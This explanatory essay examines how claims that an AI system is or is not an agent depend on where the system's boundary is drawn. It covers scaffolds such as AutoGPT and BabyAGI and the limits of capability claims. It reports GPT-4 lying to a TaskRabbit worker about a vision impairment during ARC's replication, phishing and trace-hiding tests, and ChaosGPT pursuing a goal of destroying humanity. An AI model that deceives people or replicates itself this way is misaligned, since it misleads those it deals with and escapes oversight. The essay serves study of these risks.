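# Strategic boundary-drawing in claims that an AI system is not an agent

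## What it means to say that an AI system is not an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes how large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, have added to the confusion. In some research the language model helps an existing agent plan, while in other research it is the agent.

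The claim that an AI system is not an agent can be unclear, partly because an AI product has several layers, and the speaker may mean one layer by "system" while the listener thinks of another. Developers, vendors, courts and legislators draw the system's boundary in different places, so they can reach opposite verdicts about the same technology. Sometimes this boundary-drawing is strategic, meaning that someone chooses a boundary to get a particular verdict when the purpose of the claim calls for a different boundary.

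### Four boundaries around one product

An e-mail assistant that drafts and sends replies, for example, is built around a model, which consists of the trained parameters, or weights, and the architecture that together turn an input into an output. On its own, the model receives text and returns text. It cannot open an inbox, and after it returns its text, nothing more happens until a program calls it again.

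The scaffold, which many authors call the harness, is the software around the model. It puts the morning's mail into a prompt, stores notes between calls, and sends a message when the model's output contains an instruction to send one. A model with a scaffold can work through forty e-mails while nobody is at the keyboard. The deployed system is what the company runs. It consists of the model and scaffold, access to a real account, a phishing filter, a setting that holds back mail to strangers until the user confirms it, and the buttons on the screen. The human-AI system also includes the user, who gives the instructions and reads only some of the drafts.

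Each of these boundaries contains the one before it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) divides the same material a little differently, assigning every reported result to a configuration of four parts: a model, a harness, an environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The fourth part excludes people who only bear the consequences, such as a stranger who receives a bad e-mail, because they have delegated nothing. The whole configuration is named because a change in the commands available to the model, or in how feedback reaches it, can change the results while the weights stay the same.

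Several definitions put the agent at the second boundary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the word for systems that repeatedly plan, act and adjust to the outcome, which excludes a single prompt or a fixed workflow. Self-driving cars and chess engines also have such loops and count as agents of a narrower kind. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls the language model "a brain without hands", a service that the agent calls from outside. The agent survives a change of model because its tools, memory and policies do not depend on any particular one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a similar architecture but compares the model to the cerebral cortex, since it does most of the cognitive work, while separate files hold the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The two comparisons suggest different answers about what is acting, because a company can change its model supplier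 far more easily than an animal can change its cortex.

Where a definition draws the line around an agent can have legal consequences. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines the agent as the coordinating wrapper and treats the language model as an external provider. Because the wrapper approves the model's recommendations and activates the tools, responsibility for acting on a recommendation falls on the wrapper, however inappropriate the recommendation was. This definition favors model developers over wrapper operators. A definition can have this effect without anyone intending it, and the EU AI Act also separates duties for models from duties for systems.

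Findings about a system drawn with one boundary also do not automatically apply when the boundary is drawn elsewhere. Suppose researchers ask a bare model, in a questionnaire, whether it would forward confidential mail, and it answers no. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the assumption that the assistant will then behave accordingly "scaffold-generalization". This assumption holds only if behaviour stays the same across differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The inputs alone differ a great deal, because a questionnaire item is one short question, while a scaffold delivers a long stream of mail, notes and tool results.

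### The four conditions and the choices behind them

A system needs more than a boundary to be an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal or norm that regulates its dealings with those surroundings, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. A system that lacks any one of these lacks agency.

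They argue that nobody can check any of the four conditions without first making a commitment that the condition does not supply. They call the set of these commitments a reference frame.

The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick shows how the boundary between an agent and its environment can move. Depending on the activity, the stick is part of what acts and observes or part of what the person acts on. Similarly, when a learning algorithm runs on a neural network, one researcher may count the entire network and its random-number generator as the agent, and another only the last few layers. Where they draw the boundary can change quantities that matter to the analysis, including the optimal policy (the best available rule for choosing actions).

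The second condition separates a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. To say where an action originates, an observer needs a causal model, and the answer depends on which variables the observer includes. The third condition is difficult to apply because goals are too easy to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the room to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour have the same problem, since a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. They need some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to distinguish meaningful goals from empty ones. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes the observer counts. For example, a fixed rule that assigns an output to every input gives different outputs as the inputs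 vary, but the rule itself stays the same.

These arguments are not equally troubling. The last two mostly show that people must agree on what "goal" and "adaptation" mean, which is true of most words worth arguing about. The argument about boundaries bears more directly on AI products, and it rests on a condition that Abel and colleagues have softened. Their source is a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, *Defining Agency*, which requires that a system define its *own* individuality, and which offers simple proto-cells as a paradigm. A cell that builds its own membrane leaves an observer rather little to choose. Software gives no such help. Nothing in the e-mail assistant marks the place where the assistant ends, so some person has to mark it. (Somebody who kept the 2009 wording could also conclude that the assistant is not an agent at any boundary, which would be a verdict about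 the criterion and would settle nothing about who sent the e-mail.)

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without formally defining a reference frame or offering a proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They also describe the choices as arbitrary, which seems too strong when a question has a purpose. For example, an insurer who wants to know whether a system can send email from an account without a person clicking anything has no use for a boundary around the model's weights.

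### Does this make agency a matter of perspective?

In a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that agency depends on the observer's frame. They argue that agency would then belong to the perspective rather than to the system, and could not serve as an objective feature of anything.

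The proposed alternative is a measurement that sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems map inputs straight to outputs and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states, so past inputs matter, but the rule that transforms the input stays fixed. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's earlier outputs. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough to make a system an agent.

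The objection succeeds against a loose version of frame-dependence, in which every frame is as good as every other and "it is not an agent" reflects only the speaker's choice. It is much weaker against a version that requires the speaker to name the frame. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the platform, and a person can measure either of them wrongly. Similarly, once a speaker has stated a boundary and a criterion, the facts determine whether the thing inside the boundary meets the criterion. This version rules out only the verdict given without a frame, which is not very informative about a product with four layers.

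Assigning a system to one of the three classes also requires a boundary. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a system and its environment is fuzzy, especially where one information-processing system sits inside another. Their treatment of thermostats illustrates the difficulty. They list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are feedback controllers that switch fully on or fully off, under Class II. In their simulation, a regular square wave switches the Class I thermostat regardless of the input, whereas a thermostat on a wall switches because the room got cold. The wall thermostat is a memoryless switch if the boundary excludes the feedback through the room, but the system has a state if the boundary includes that feedback. Since a system takes the class of its highest-order process, widening the boundary can raise its class but never lower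 it.

A language model's class should likewise depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. With its weights frozen, the model applies a fixed rule, which looks like Class II at most. If the system includes the training run, in which the model's outputs lead to changes in the weights, then the rule changes with past outputs, as Class III requires. The classes may well be useful, but a person has to choose the boundary before applying them.

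### A loop that keeps 20 units in stock

A shopkeeper puts a language model in a loop to keep 20 units of a product on the shelf. Every evening the scaffold counts the stock, writes the count and the target into a prompt, and sends the model's answer to the supplier as an order. When the stock is 14, the order is 6. If the shopkeeper then raises the target to 30, the order for the same stock is 16. The model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the target in the prompt has changed.

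If the shop adds one safeguard to the version it runs, so that any order for more than 10 units needs the shopkeeper's approval, the results for the four conditions are as follows.

| Boundary | Separate from its surroundings? | Source of its actions? | Has a goal? | Adapts towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, as a file of weights | No, it returns a number when called | Doubtful, the target arrives in the prompt | Doubtful, nothing carries over between calls |
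| Model with scaffold | Yes, as the loop and its files | Yes, the loop runs every evening | Yes, if a stored target counts | Yes, each count corrects the next order |
| Deployed system | Yes, including its access to the supplier | Yes for 6 units; 16 units wait for a click | Yes, the same stored target | Yes, within the approval limit |
| Human-AI system | Yes, though the shopkeeper has a life outside it | Yes, for both orders | Yes, and it sets the target itself | Yes, and it can revise the target |

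"The AI is not an agent" is a fair description of the first row and hard to defend for the second. In the third row, the answer depends on the size of the order. The system in the last row easily counts as an agent because it includes a human being, but this also makes it easy to claim that the shopkeeper is the agent and everything else is the shopkeeper's instrument. A tool claim says that an AI system is an instrument of its user and does not act towards goals itself. Someone can reach a tool claim by drawing the system's boundary around the weights alone, or by widening it to include a person who can take the credit and the blame.

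The column on goals shows that the result depends on the criterion for agency as well as the boundary. *AI Wellbeing* would count the shop's "desire" even though it is in a file outside the model. A stricter tradition would not. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), the condition on norms requires the system to determine its own goals. The shopkeeper chose both 20 and 30, so on that reading the first three rows fail and only the human-AI system passes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) is less strict. Its "functional agency" requires autonomy in the means towards a specified goal but does not require a system to generate its own goals, so the loop can qualify. A judgement that something is or is not an agent is therefore relative to both a boundary and a criterion, and is incomplete unless both are specified.

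### What if an order brought twice as much?

The most exact criterion available comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In its standard example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes right when the cheese is there with probability 0.9. If that probability drops to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, it goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this criterion, because it would not grow if somebody widened the pipe.

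For the shop, write *T* for the target, *s* for the stock, and *k* for the number of units that arrive for each unit ordered. The best order is

(*T* − *s*) / *k*.

With *k* = 1 this gives the 6 and the 16 above. The jump from 6 to 16 does not prove agency, because a pocket calculator that subtracts *s* from *T* makes the same jump. Kenton and colleagues count an output as a decision only if the rule behind it responds to a change in what makes an outcome good, and stops responding when the output no longer has any effect. The calculator fails the second condition, because it would still return 6 for one target and 16 for the other if the supplier closed and the output had no effect.

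So *k* is the thing to change. If the supplier switches to packs of two without announcing it, an order for 6 brings 12 and leaves 26 on the shelf. The right order would have been 3.

If the weights are fixed and the prompt contains only the count and the target, the model will return 6 again the next time the shelf falls to 14, and the shop will overshoot again. By this criterion, the system is not an agent. It is like Kenton and colleagues' thermostat, which carries on as before even after somebody has altered its heater to cool the room.

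The model together with its training process is an agent, because the combination adapts. If developers had trained the model in shops where every order arrived double, it would have learned to order half. Kenton and colleagues draw this conclusion for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. They count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, since the policy no longer changes after training. They add that finding goal-directed behaviour often requires including the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

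One commenter on *discovering agents*, the forum post that presented the paper, objected that most readers take agents to be physical systems, and that a system plus its creation process is a strange candidate for an agent. One of the paper's authors described the thermostat as inheriting its agency from its designers. He contrasted it with "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them, and he called his thoughts on the distinction half-developed.

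The phrase "weights held fixed" is less decisive for language models than it was for the policies of 2022. If the scaffold logs deliveries and pastes the log into the prompt (ordered 6, received 12), a capable model will now return an order of 3 with the same weights. The policy has changed if it is the rule that the shop follows on a given evening, but not if it is the fixed function from the entire log to an order. Kenton and colleagues use the first reading for repeated choices in an appendix, where a program that picks among options with uncertain rewards adjusts its later policy in light of an earlier reward. Miehling and colleagues, who build on the same criterion, also use it. They credit LLMs with adapting through context while the parameters stay fixed, and they exclude thermostats. Fixed weights therefore do little to settle whether the shop's system is an agent, which depends on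 whether the scaffold reports the results of earlier orders to the model.

The criterion's result also depends on which variables the model includes, as Abel and colleagues point out. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer that a factory builds from it, and the correctness of the readings. If the model includes all three, the method identifies the blueprint as the decision, but if the blueprint is left out, it identifies the thermometer instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the method needs "mechanism variables", which describe how each ordinary variable depends on its causes, and that nobody has defined what makes something a mechanism. Essentially the same causal model can be written with or without these variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one version.

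How serious this problem is remains unsettled. The paper concedes that using coarser or finer variables may affect whether the method finds any agent. In the forum discussion, the same author expected such changes to alter the number of agents but still leave some agency, though he had no results to support this. His guess looks right for the stock-keeping loop as long as the boundary includes the training process or the delivery log. If the boundary excludes both, there is no longer an agent.

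### Honest narrowness and strategic boundary-drawing

Drawing the boundary around an agent in the wrong place can unintentionally lead to a wrong safety conclusion. Kenton and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning system in which one component (the critic) estimates the rewards of possible actions and another (the actor) acts on those estimates. The researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out an apparently reasonable way to diagram this system with the critic as the only agent. Analysing that diagram leads to the conclusion that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this plainly wrong, because the actor and critic together are trying to influence both. The error came from modelling the actor as passive.

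Boundary-drawing is strategic only if the boundary does not fit the purpose of the claim and somebody chose it for the verdict it yields. A narrow boundary does not by itself meet either condition. For example, a researcher who compares how accurately three models calculate orders has good reason to draw the boundary around the weights. If she writes that the models place no orders themselves, she is right, and her readers miss nothing they need for the comparison.

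In another setting, an insurer asks the vendor of the stock-keeping product whether the product can spend the shop's money without anyone's approval, and the vendor gives the same answer, that the model only suggests numbers. This is true of the model but does not answer the question, because an order for 6 units goes to the supplier without human review. The boundary that fits the insurer's purpose is the deployed system, including its access to the supplier and its approval limit of 10 units. The reply was strategic if the vendor chose to describe the model because that answer was reassuring, but the person who wrote it may have known about the model and not about the approval limit. An outsider can see the mismatch but not the motive. Some patterns raise suspicion, such as calling a product an agent in the brochure and a tool in the incident report, but they do not prove intent. The fair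 way to report such a case is to state what the vendor claimed, at which boundary and to whom, and to allege a motive only where a document supports it.

Wide boundaries deserve the same scrutiny. Suppose the vendor had told the insurer that "the shopkeeper and the assistant decide together". That is accurate for the order of 16 units, because the shopkeeper has to click, but inaccurate for the order of 6, because the shopkeeper took no part in it.

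## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: GPT-4 in a loop, spring 2023

In the spring of 2023, two small programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, ran GPT-4 in a loop, turning a language model that only returns text into a system that could make plans and act on them. People who worried about advanced AI had argued for a decade about whether anyone would want to do this.

### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky suggested that developers could build advanced AI as a tool that gives advice and leaves the acting to people. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He complained, among other things, that the institute took for granted that such an AI would be an agent.

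In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action. A tool shows a person the result, along with the action's likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software. He guessed, without much confidence, that this would also be true of very intelligent systems. Since a tool has no instruction to maximise anything, he saw no reason to expect its advice to be deceptive.

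Karnofsky was careful to specify that he meant Google Maps as a complete software package, including the display of the map. Because the software displays the route, a driver has to act on it. If an engineer removed the display and connected the route-finder to a self-driving car, the same code would be part of an agent. So his argument supports the claim that a deployed system is a tool, but not the same claim about a component that other people can connect to whatever they like.

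The essayist Gwern Branwen replied, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people would make such connections because agents are more useful. The person who checks a tool's advice is often the slowest part of the process. If checking takes a fraction *h* of the time for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay at a trading firm, so the limit is a factor of two, while a rival firm that removes the overseer has no such limit.

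Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because choosing which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run are all actions that improve an answer. The essay includes a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help, but the programs of 2023 had not.

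Gwern's attack on the boundary is less convincing. He sees no hard line between an algorithm and its environment, because drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic it predicts. But Karnofsky had not denied that advice has effects, and a program can cause a traffic jam without aiming at one. A forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes a more direct path from tool to agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources at hand, one of those resources is the AI itself, and the best plan may be to run it as an agent. In 2023, people ran GPT-4 as an agent without first getting that recommendation from a tool.

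### What the Alignment Research Center tested

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, which describes the model's risks and the tests that OpenAI and others ran. OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help.

ARC tested GPT-4 in a simple loop rather than alone. The loop let the model run code, reason in text before answering, and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then asked whether this program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust if it started with a rented cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model API (the paid connection through which other software calls a model). The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language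 model on a new server, and hiding traces on the current one.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. It could not train the model further on examples of the tasks (fine-tuning), and it never had the final version, which had a longer context and solved problems better. The system card says that a reliable judgement would need experiments with the final model and with ARC's own fine-tuning. ARC's evaluation team, later renamed METR, has since described the work as an informal pilot, done under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access that a proper evaluation needs.

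In the test's best-known episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. When ARC prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes explained how the team she led had set this up. The model had no good way of using the internet, so a person acted as its browser and followed commands such as "click on this". In some tests, people also picked the most promising of several outputs or corrected mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove. Barnes nevertheless said the model carried out the steps itself after the team had described the task and tools. *AI Finds A Way* (2026)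 emphasises the human role more, describing the episode as heavily engineered, with a person suggesting and facilitating actions.

ARC wanted to know how far GPT-4 could possibly get, so helping it past minor obstacles made the test more cautious, and its failure even with help is better evidence of safety than a failure without it. For someone who wants to show that GPT-4 takes initiative, the same help weakens the evidence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits one of OpenAI's models with planning to have a person solve the CAPTCHA. But the system card lists getting TaskRabbit workers to complete simple tasks among the things ARC was testing, so although GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself, the plan came at least partly from the testers. People who argue that AI systems are agents can also draw the boundary in the wrong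 place, in this case by crediting the model alone with a result that also depended on a loop and several people.

On its website, the team, then called ARC Evals, gave "This AI model can't autonomously replicate" as an example of a safety argument. The claim is about a model, but the evidence came from a model in a particular loop, and somebody else could write a better loop.

### How the two programs worked

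Many people were soon trying. Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle who did not consider himself a software developer, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their businesses and wondered whether he could automate the whole process. He tweeted about his prototype on 26 March, and according to VentureBeat he launched BabyAGI a few days later. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March, a date given by Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*

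Suppose that a user wants BabyAGI to prepare a podcast episode about coffee prices. The program goes through the following steps.

1. The user types the objective and a first task, such as "make a list of things to do".
2. The program takes the task at the top of its list and sends it to GPT-4, together with the objective and the results of related earlier tasks.
3. GPT-4 returns some text, which the program treats as the result of the task.
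4. The program stores the result in Pinecone, a database that can later find passages with a similar meaning.
5. The program calls the model again to ask which new tasks follow from the result, and once more to put the list in order.
6. The program returns to step 2 with the new task at the top.

Nothing in this list is an action on the outside world. Kahn reports that Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses. If a task was to invite a guest, GPT-4 could write the invitation, but the program would file the text and go on to the next task without sending it. Other developers, including the team behind LangChain, a popular toolkit for linking prompts together, soon made versions that acted on the internet.

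Auto-GPT could act from the beginning. The user gave it a goal, and the program sent GPT-4 a prompt containing that goal and a list of available commands, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. GPT-4 returned a short plan and one command. The program executed the command, saved the output to its memory and included it in the next prompt, and GPT-4 then chose another command. By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each command, but the user could switch this off. With approval on, it resembled Karnofsky's tool, which shows a person a proposed action and waits. Switching approval off made it an agent by his definition, though the model and nearly all the code stayed the same. Because calculation and execution are separable, as Karnofsky correctly argued, Richards could add the execution himself without asking OpenAI to change the model.

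The scaffold and the model each supplied part of what Abel and colleagues require of an agent. The running program and its files gave the system a boundary. The loop made the system a source of actions because it kept calling GPT-4 after the user had stopped typing, though GPT-4 chose what to do next. The original BabyAGI barely meets this requirement, because it affected little besides its own task list. The user supplied the goal. The scaffold repeated it in every prompt, because GPT-4 has no memory between calls, and GPT-4 broke it into smaller tasks.

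The scaffold gave GPT-4 the opportunity to adapt by storing each result and passing it back, but it could not make GPT-4 recognise that a result was bad and try something else. Whether a model in a scaffold adapts depends mostly on the model.

### Enthusiasm and results

According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Auto-GPT passed 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub on 21 April, less than a month after its launch, and had more stars than the programming language Go. But a star is only a bookmark, and Auto-GPT and BabyAGI both took some technical skill to run. The number of people who used AgentGPT, a version that ran in a web browser, is perhaps a better sign of how many wanted to try these programs. VentureBeat reported that it had more than 280,000 users in the nine days after its launch on 8 April, even though it could not yet browse the web.

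The results were poor. Sequoia Capital, which had tried building such agents and was enthusiastic about their future, found that they got stuck repeating a task or invented a step they could not get past. The agents also learned nothing between runs, because users started a new one each time. Jim Fan, a scientist at Nvidia, called AutoGPT a fun experiment and warned that most of the impressive demonstrations were "heavily cherry-picked".

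Daniel Jeffries, who had worked at the AI company Stability AI, told VentureBeat that Auto-GPT's reasoning failed 15 to 30% of the time. He did not explain how he had measured this, but even a 15% failure rate would be a serious problem for a program that works in many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the program never recovers from a failure, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A ten-step task would succeed about 20% of the time if each step had a 15% failure rate, and about 3% of the time if each had a 30% failure rate. These figures are only illustrative, since real programs sometimes recover and not every error matters, but they show why a model that seems reliable when it answers a single question can be nearly useless in a loop.

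In an ordinary chat, the user prevents much of the model's drift. Some people who tried both AutoGPT and BabyAGI found that GPT-4 went off course on jobs it had handled well in conversation, such as writing chapters from an outline. One of them concluded that he had underestimated how much his own corrections helped. He noticed only when he stopped making them that the coherence he had credited to the model came partly from the human-AI system.

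A loop that repeats a failed search ten times also does badly by Kenton and colleagues' criterion, because it does not change its policy in response to what its actions achieve. While it repeats the search, it is like their thermostat in this respect. Auto-GPT was therefore an agent only some of the time, even though it had every component an agent needs.

ARC Evals reached a similar result with more careful tests. Its first public report describes four agents that combined versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude with scaffolds "along the lines of Auto-GPT". The team gave the agents twelve tasks of increasing difficulty, and the agents completed only the easiest. In the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the target's name, made an unconvincing login page, and kept clicking on the wrong part of a web host's page, so the site never went online.

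ARC Evals concluded that casual users of these models were unlikely to be able to create dangerous autonomous agents. That is a much better safety claim than "this model can't autonomously replicate", because it specifies who is building the agent and with which models. ARC Evals added that its results did not set a robust upper limit on performance, since better scaffolds and fine-tuning could improve it, and later studies measured such gains.

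In one of the first uses of AutoGPT, an anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* reports that ChaosGPT ran a few Google searches for destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear bomb, and tweeted about it. According to the newsletter, it lacked both the intelligence and the means to do worse. Whether GPT-4 was a tool made no difference to people's safety, because the user had already built a system that pursued the goal, though ineffectively.

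By late 2023 the excitement had faded, and the internet had not obviously filled with the autonomous bots some people had predicted. This was evidence about how good the models were, but only weak evidence that they would remain tools, because people had shown within weeks that they were willing to remove the human from the loop whether or not the result worked.

### "A tool, not a creature"

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to the rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning about superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence, suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him for his biggest nightmare. Altman answered the part about jobs, saying that it was important to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not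 a creature", that people have a great deal of control over it, and that such systems were good at doing tasks rather than jobs.

The claim names the model, and Altman made it to legislators who were considering how to regulate AI. He did not mention the programs that other people had built on GPT-4. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, had already raised AutoGPT in his opening statement, pointing out that it could write code and had direct access to the internet. (Marcus said that it followed the plug-ins that OpenAI released a month after GPT-4. By Kahn's dating, Auto-GPT appeared in the same month as GPT-4.)

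OpenAI's system card had drawn a wider boundary two months earlier. It recommends testing models like GPT-4 as parts of the complex systems in which developers deploy them, which include tools, people and institutions. In one example, an outside expert connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search, a synthesis planner and a program that checks whether a chemical is for sale. The expert chose a harmless starting point, a leukaemia drug, and the combined system found alternative compounds that were for sale. The same procedure could work with a dangerous starting point.

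For a question about jobs, drawing the boundary around the model alone is probably too narrow. Whether GPT-4 replaces a worker depends heavily on what the employer builds around it, and the loops were meant to take it from doing tasks to doing a job. But the transcript doesn't show that Altman chose this boundary because it gave a reassuring answer. "Creature" suggests a living thing with its own desires, and he may have been warning against that picture without thinking about loops. In the same answer, he predicted that GPT-4 would entirely automate some jobs. When Marcus complained that he had not named his worst fear, Altman said the technology could cause significant harm to the world.

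So the statement was roughly true of GPT-4 as a model, and a senator could learn very little from it about Auto-GPT.

### The user who presses start

A defender of Altman's description could say that Auto-GPT changes nothing, because the user chooses the goal, pays for every call to the model and can stop the program at any time. A dishwasher is still a tool even though the person who starts it does not watch each jet of water. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, another forum post, asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal.

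There may be no difference at the machine level, but this hurts the tool claim as much as it helps. The tool claim is that the system is the user's instrument and does not itself act towards goals. The defender has made a good case for the first part, but the second does not follow, because an instrument can also pursue a goal, as a sheepdog or an employee at work does.

Which part matters depends on why someone is asking. If Auto-GPT buys the wrong thing and the question is who should pay, it may be sensible to treat the program as the user's tool. Karnofsky's safety argument relied on the second part, because he thought tools were safer when a person considers each action before anything happens. A user who turns off approval has given that up. Kahn mentions the danger that such a program will buy items or make appointments the user never intended. Setting the goal does not prevent this,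 because a short goal leaves most of the decisions to the program. Being able to stop the program helps only if the user notices the mistake in time.

### From the scaffold into the weights

ARC Evals had already concluded that training a model for other purposes could make it significantly better at acting autonomously. OpenAI fine-tuned the launch version of GPT-4 to be more helpful and less harmful, without trying to make it more autonomous, and an agent built on it completed three more of the twelve tasks than one built on the earlier version.

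Improvement was slow at first. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the newer model GPT-4o, even with suitable tools, completed some steps of the replication tasks but finished none of the tasks in 100 trials. With the best scaffolds then publicly available, the model solved 19% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software.

Developers then began to train models directly on long tasks that require tools. A model might work on a fault in a large program by reading files, running tests and trying repairs, and the training process would reinforce the outputs that led to a working repair. Over many such tasks, the weights come to encode habits that Auto-GPT's prompts had tried to produce by instruction, such as making a plan, checking whether a command worked and trying something different when it did not. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* argues that training for effectiveness tends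 to make AIs behave more like agents, and that AI companies want this because their customers do. This is Gwern's economic argument again, and it has aged better than the claim that nearly all AI would stay in tool mode. (Some researchers still want to build models that avoid agency altogether.)

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026, broadly resembles Auto-GPT. The user runs it on their own computer, connects it to a model from one of the large developers, and sends it instructions through a messaging app. It keeps notes in files and can call the model on a schedule, without a new message from the user. The scaffold therefore still provides the trigger, the memory and the access to accounts. But BabyAGI needed separate prompts to create tasks and put them in order. A model trained on long tasks can do most of this within its own output, so its developer has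 already done the work that Nakajima and Richards were trying to do with prompts.

The statement "the model is not an agent" is still true, since a bare model does not start its own actions, but it is less useful than it was in 2023. At that time, a simple loop around GPT-4 produced a program that drifted off task or got stuck. The same loop now produces a program that can plan and persist, because a 2026 model already has those abilities.

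## Capability claims that scaffolding overtakes

Suppose a developer says that its model cannot run a phishing campaign. Anyone who wants to run one will use whatever scaffold works, so the claim has to hold for every scaffold that people may build while the model is in use. But the evidence for it comes only from the scaffolds that the testers tried.

Testers try a model in a few scaffolds and report its best score. A claim that the model cannot do a task concerns its highest score over all possible scaffolds, and the reported score is only a lower bound on that. Failures in the scaffolds already tried therefore never quite establish the claim, because a single success in a new scaffold would refute it.

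Testers can narrow the gap through elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. They can improve the prompt, supply tools, allow many attempts, or fine-tune the model on similar tasks, though ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong for any model. A programmer could write a scaffold that runs the whole campaign itself and ignores the model's output, which nobody would call a capability of the model. So "cannot" has to mean that no scaffold succeeds while leaving a substantial part of the work to the model. People disagree about what counts as substantial, and some of the benchmark disputes below are partly about this.

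### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a finished model can be improved. It defines a "post-training enhancement" as any technique that improves a model after its main training run, and sorts these techniques into five overlapping types.

The gains are hard to compare, because ten more points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten more points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues convert them all into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Take a model trained with compute *C*, add the enhancement, and measure its score. Then estimate the compute *C*′ that an unenhanced model of the same family would need to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain is

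*C*′ / *C*.

Toolformer, for example, is a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although its training took about 1.5×10²² operations and GPT-3's took about 3.1×10²³, roughly 20 times as many. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 20. On translation the factor was about 1, meaning no gain, even though one of the tools was a translator.

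| Type | Example | Estimated gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation | Fine-tuning, about 0.1% of training compute |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | About 10 times the compute per answer |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times the compute per answer |
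| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% of training compute, and 200 times the compute per answer |
| Better data | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% of training compute |

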